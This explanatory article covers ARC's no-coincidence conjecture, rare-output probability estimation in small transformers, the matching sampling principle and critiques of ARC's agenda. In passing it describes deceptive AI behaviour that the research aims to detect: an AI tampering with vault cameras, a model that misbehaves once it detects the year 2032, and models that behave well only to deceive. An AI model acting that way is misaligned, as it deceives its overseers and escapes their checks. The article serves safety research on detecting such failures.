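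In the comments, glauberdebona suggested that under stronger assumptions the running time might grow only in proportion to the logarithm of 1/ε. Neyman pointed out that the conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so a polynomial-time verifier could make ε smaller than the share of a single circuit and would never be wrong. Neyman thinks such an equivalence is unlikely to have an easy proof.

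Even the slow version needs an extra assumption, because the conjecture does not rule out that V accepts f(C) for every false alarm C, which would make δ zero. The post therefore assumes what it calls Reduction-Regularity, which says that a single δ above zero works for every NP problem L whose "yes" cases all lack P and make up at most 1% of the circuits without P. For each such L, there must be an efficient translation f from L to the problem of lacking P such that, if C is random and f(C) lacks P, then f(C) lies outside L with probability at least δ.

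This is doubtful because efficient translations tend to produce very regular circuits. The translation that proves P coNP-hard fills C with idle gates, so a verifier that accepts every circuit with too many idle gates would accept every circuit this translation produces, which makes δ zero. The idle gates come from the step that turns satisfiability problems into circuits. That step is also part of glauberdebona's suggestion to translate into satisfiability first and then back into circuits, which might remove any telltale structure.

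A less obvious translation might do better, but a verifier that accepts circuits with short descriptions could still accept its output. If f(C) takes noticeably more bits to specify than C, then C and the program for f together form a short description of f(C), so the verifier would accept f(C) unless f took longer to run than the verifier allows. Against such verifiers, the assumption requires either translations that barely enlarge the circuit or slow ones whose outputs still look random, and the post constructs neither.

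glauberdebona considers Reduction-Regularity quite reasonable and suggests testing it by experiment, while Hilton saw no reason why it should be true. glauberdebona also thinks amplification should lower our confidence in the conjecture, though it is unclear by how much, because the conjecture would then imply something stronger. Hilton finds the amplified version plausible when the required resources grow this fast, so even an unconditional proof of amplification would hardly change Hilton's view.

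### Who believes it, and where it stands

ARC believes the conjecture, and glauberdebona is inclined to think it false. Neyman reports that many theoretical computer scientists share glauberdebona's view. He did his doctorate in Columbia University's theory group and mentions discussing the conjecture with a few professors, but this is weak evidence of opinion in the field, and he does not give the skeptics' reasons. Believing that NP ≠ coNP would not be enough reason to reject the conjecture, because V can accept the circuits that make P hard to decide in the standard proof.

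The conjecture appears to be open as of early December 2026, with no known proof, disproof or conditional refutation. ARC was no longer working on it directly when Neyman published it. During 2025 ARC focused on a more specific goal, outperforming random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks, as described in *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025).

On 4 December 2026, ARC announced a counterexample to a claim from this later work. The claim was that, for every computation on random inputs, some method that works from the computation's internal description can estimate the average output strictly better than random sampling does. The counterexample does not affect the computational no-coincidence conjecture. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found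 it during a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI.

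## Why ARC wants explanations of neural networks

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its loss is low, meaning that its predictions on the training data are close to correct on average. Random weights would almost never achieve this. They typically do no better than guessing evenly among all possible next words, which would give the right word a probability of 0.002% if there were 50,000 to choose from. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore treats a trained network's low loss as a surprising mathematical fact, like property P in a circuit, and infers from Gowers's principle that something in the network's structure explains it. ARC says that it might give up this belief and change direction if the conjecture were disproved.

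ARC wants an explanation of the whole network in a formal language, which an algorithm could use to answer questions about the network's behaviour. People would not have to understand the explanation, and Neyman and colleagues expect that it could be as long as the list of weights and just as unreadable. Most research on the inner workings of networks looks for parts that a person can make sense of, but ARC thinks it unsafe to assume that these will include the parts that matter for safety.

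The conjecture supports this plan only indirectly, because low loss is a different property from P and ordinary neural networks are not reversible. The conjecture's first clause covers every circuit with P, including any that training might produce, and random circuits serve only as the standard for what is surprising. Dunbar and Aaronson's version is about neural networks, but it also uses random ones as its standard.

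The conjecture would also allow explanations that are useless for safety. If a training run produced a circuit with property P, a record of the run could serve as the advice string. The record would show where the circuit came from, but ARC needs explanations that help predict how a circuit behaves on new inputs.

### Heuristic arguments

ARC models such explanations on heuristic arguments, the subject of *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. The presumption is that quantities are independent unless there is reason to think otherwise.

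Suppose a circuit outputs 1 if two conditions hold: x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. On random bits, each condition holds with probability 1/4, so if they were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability 1/16. But both conditions use x₂, so this estimate counts it twice. Correcting for this raises the estimate to 1/8, which is exact because the circuit needs only three bits to be 1. In a large circuit, further connections could raise or lower the estimate again.

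A verifier for the conjecture could check arguments of this kind. It might start from the random-permutation estimate and raise it when the advice string describes structure in the circuit, such as n bits that pass through unchanged. It would accept once P is no longer implausible. The difficulty is designing rules under which no advice string can raise the estimate for a typical random circuit. Mathematicians have formal languages for proofs, but nobody has built one for heuristic arguments in general.

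### What the explanations are for

One intended use of explanations is mechanistic anomaly detection, noticing when a model's output looks good for an unusual reason. ARC's standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. The cameras normally show the diamond because it is there, but they would show the same picture if the AI had tampered with them. Given an explanation of why the picture normally looks right, an algorithm could flag cases where it looks right for some other reason. In June 2026, ARC researcher Michael Winer wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had yet turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, and that it was mostly on hold.

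The other use is low probability estimation, or estimating how often a model does something too rare to appear in random samples. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests will miss the failure 99.9% of the time. If it handled a billion requests a day, it would still fail about once a day, and an attacker who looked for the failure could cause it more often. In a talk on *Low probability estimation*, Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

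Developers could also use a good estimate in training. They could build a detector that flags catastrophic outputs, estimate how often the model triggers it, and adjust the weights to lower that estimate, without first finding an input that causes a catastrophe.

### Experiments on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a version of the problem small enough to check the answers. They used one-, two- and four-layer transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Each model reads a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks the next one from a vocabulary of 48,262. The inputs came from eight random sources, including hexadecimal characters, Python code and Spanish, and each token in an input was drawn independently. The rare event was the model picking a particular target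 token.

For each model and source, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs and chose 256 targets with probabilities between 10^(-9) and 10^(-5). The probabilities of the rarest targets are still uncertain, because a target with probability 10^(-9) turns up only about four times in that many runs. The methods under test could run the model only 2^16 (65,536) times. With that many runs, random sampling would produce even the most common targets less than once on average, so it would usually give an estimate of zero.

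Two methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target more common and then corrects for the change. If an input is a thousand times more likely under the new distribution, a hit on it counts one thousandth as much. One changed the probability of each input token separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

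The other two methods estimate the probability without finding any input that produces the target. Quadratic logit decomposition records the network's internal activations just before the output and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The second method, which is the simplest, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

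Both kinds of importance sampling beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve barely beat the best constant guess, which stood in for random sampling. Changing tokens separately worked better on smaller models, and the random walk worked better on larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

The ranking depends partly on the scoring. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the loss

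p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low gets a loss of 6.7, but one ten times too high gets only 1.4. An estimate of zero would get an infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. They got the same ranking with a more symmetrical loss.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment, objecting that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest targets and returned zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest targets. They point out that uncorrelated parts need not be independent, so the error comes from a presumption of independence that the method doesn't correct.

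Their own method estimates the rare event's probability in stages. It estimates how often the target's score passes a low threshold, then how often those cases pass a higher one, and so on, and multiplies the results. Thirty stages, each with probability one half, would give about 10^(-9). Under a nearly symmetrical loss, this method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more than overestimates, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its errors were overestimates.

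These are early results. The models are tiny by current standards, the inputs are artificial, and a developer worried about a single output token could block it. Real catastrophes would involve long outputs or sequences of actions.

ARC remains interested in methods that use a model's internals because importance sampling has to find an example of the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function with 256 output bits. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but treating the function as random gives that output a probability of 2^(-256), or about 10^(-77).

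### The matching sampling principle

In November 2025, Neyman and colleagues generalized this preference into a claim they call the matching sampling principle. In one of their examples, a detector reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows this structure can instead estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs.

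According to the principle, every network architecture M has an estimator G that can match random sampling. For all weights θ there must be an advice string a, at most proportional in length to the number of weights, such that G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network and satisfies

E_c[(G(θ, a, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].

Here x is the random input over which G estimates the average output, and c is a randomly chosen question about the network. Without c, the advice string could contain the answer. The right-hand side is the average squared error of an estimate from 1/ε² random samples. For a yes-or-no output that is "yes" half the time, 10,000 samples give a typical error of 0.005, and G's typical error must be no larger.

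G must also be mechanistic, which ARC defines only informally. A mechanistic estimator works from the network's internal description and never extrapolates from inputs it has checked to inputs it hasn't. Suppose a heuristic argument gives an average output of 0, and G then checks 100 of the 2^n inputs and gets 1 each time. Random sampling would estimate the average as 1, but G, with no other information, should estimate it as 100/2^n.

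An example shows why ARC thinks such a cautious method can keep up with sampling. Suppose a simple heuristic argument predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 50% of inputs, but the true figure is 49%. If the difference comes from gates that share inputs, the advice string can describe this. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and by chance the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. Then the advice string can list the ten bits, and G can check the settings. If G has time for only 512 of them, it does only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle guarantees only that G can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure.

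Neyman and colleagues reported the most progress on random problems, where G needs no advice. These included estimating how often a random vector lies on the positive side of each of k random planes, and estimating the average output of a very wide random network with a fixed number of layers. Their algorithm for the network problem tracks means, variances and correlations among several quantities at once from layer to layer. At the time, they had an empirical demonstration and a sketch of a proof. Winer later called this algorithm one of the crown jewels of the approach. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites others to improve on it in a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes.

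Trained networks are harder. Neyman and colleagues studied a two-layer network in which training changes only the second layer. They could fit the necessary description of the network into the advice string, but did not yet have an efficient way to compute the answer from it in general.

The principle is more demanding than the conjecture in that G has to produce an accurate number within a fixed budget, while V only has to accept or reject and may take any polynomial amount of time. But it is less demanding about advice, since V has to handle misleading advice about random circuits and G doesn't.

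### Finding the advice

Both statements assert only that suitable advice exists, but safety work also requires finding it. ARC has long recognised this problem. Its *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls finding sufficiently specific explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plan, because there was no simple, intuitive argument that it should be feasible.

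Most cryptographers believe that obfuscation can hide everything about a program from an efficient observer except what the program does. If a network's weights were that obscure, no efficient method could recover an explanation from them. ARC therefore wants to record structure as it forms during training. In Neyman and colleagues' "train and explain" version of the principle, an explaining algorithm is given the random choices made in training and must produce the advice in about the time training takes. This might double the cost of training, which they consider well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

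In the full plan Winer describes, developers would detect structure during training, turn it into advice for a mechanistic estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and train the model to reduce that probability. Winer's best guess is that the advice should take the form of compressed descriptions. For example, a short program containing the rules of the game and the learning algorithm can reproduce AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human games, but the program takes very long to run. A series of longer but faster programs might be more useful as advice.

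But there is little evidence for this part of the plan so far. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag".

### The counterexample of December 2026

Because "mechanistic" has no exact definition, nobody can state the matching sampling principle as a fully formal conjecture. ARC hoped to get around this by proving a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total error. Random sampling has an infinite total error, because its expected squared error after m samples is proportional to 1/m, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The mechanistic estimator would therefore be better than sampling by a logarithmic factor. Researchers, or AI systems, could then have searched for estimators with finite total error without deciding what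 counts as mechanistic.

Hilton and colleagues verified the OpenAI model's counterexample in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The counterexample refutes a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator looks up data. Extending the counterexample to running time may require an assumption about computational hardness, but ARC considers the main version very likely false too. The speedup exists in some cases, including for a standard type of random logical formula.

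ARC says that the result does not refute the matching sampling principle, and calls it "only a small negative update" on the principle and on its agenda as a whole. The principle could still be true, because it may still be possible to match sampling even if it is impossible to beat it. The size of the update is ARC's judgment of its own programme. The formal substitute had another weakness, because some methods that choose their samples very evenly also beat random sampling but are not mechanistic. Still, without this substitute, ARC has no formal version of its central claim that anyone could prove or refute.

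### Matolcsi's objections

The most detailed criticism of the plan is *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), which David Matolcsi wrote after working at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He put the ambitious plan's chance of success at about zero, and reported that ARC's researchers usually said 10–20%.

Matolcsi doubts the no-coincidence principle even within mathematics. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four there is a square table with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two different rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC could not find a simple heuristic argument for it.

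Matolcsi's greatest concern was what he calls empirical regularities. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training data does, and the network contains no deeper reason. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it may also take as given that the model behaves well when asked to, the explanation won't reveal when a model behaves well only in order to deceive. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities an explanation may take as given.

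He also saw no way to direct the search for explanations. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned about gravity. A search that favors deeper explanations might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the network that matters for deception.

A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and takes only facts about the data as given. For instance, ARC would have to derive how much losing a queen hurts a chess program's chances against a particular opponent, which it might earlier have accepted without explanation. The search no longer requires choosing which behaviours to explain, because a single explanation covers the whole network and the estimator works out unstructured details as it is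 given more compute.

This only partly answers the objection about Newton's theory, because ARC must still decide which facts about the data to model. ARC would prefer the simplest facts that suffice. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

A related worry is that an explanation of a language model might be little more than a compressed table of the facts it has learned. Neyman and colleagues allow an explanation to be as long as the list of weights, which is long enough to include such a table. The ARC researcher accepts that pure memorisation may have no shorter explanation, but expects a model capable of dangerous behaviour to also contain mechanisms for planning and inference, whose effects an explanation could derive from the facts.

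Another objection is that an explanation of an AI that delegates work may have to assume that other agents competently pursue their goals. That assumption could hide the misconduct that the explanation is meant to reveal. The ARC researcher agreed, and said that the plan offers no guarantee about further AI systems that an AI builds. Matolcsi also asked what ARC would do if a company reused a model whose early training nobody had monitored, and thought that the company might have to start from scratch.

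Matolcsi said he would be extremely impressed by a single method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, where brute facts in the data are not a problem. Under the revised plan, such tasks are the natural test, but ARC has so far succeeded mainly with random networks.
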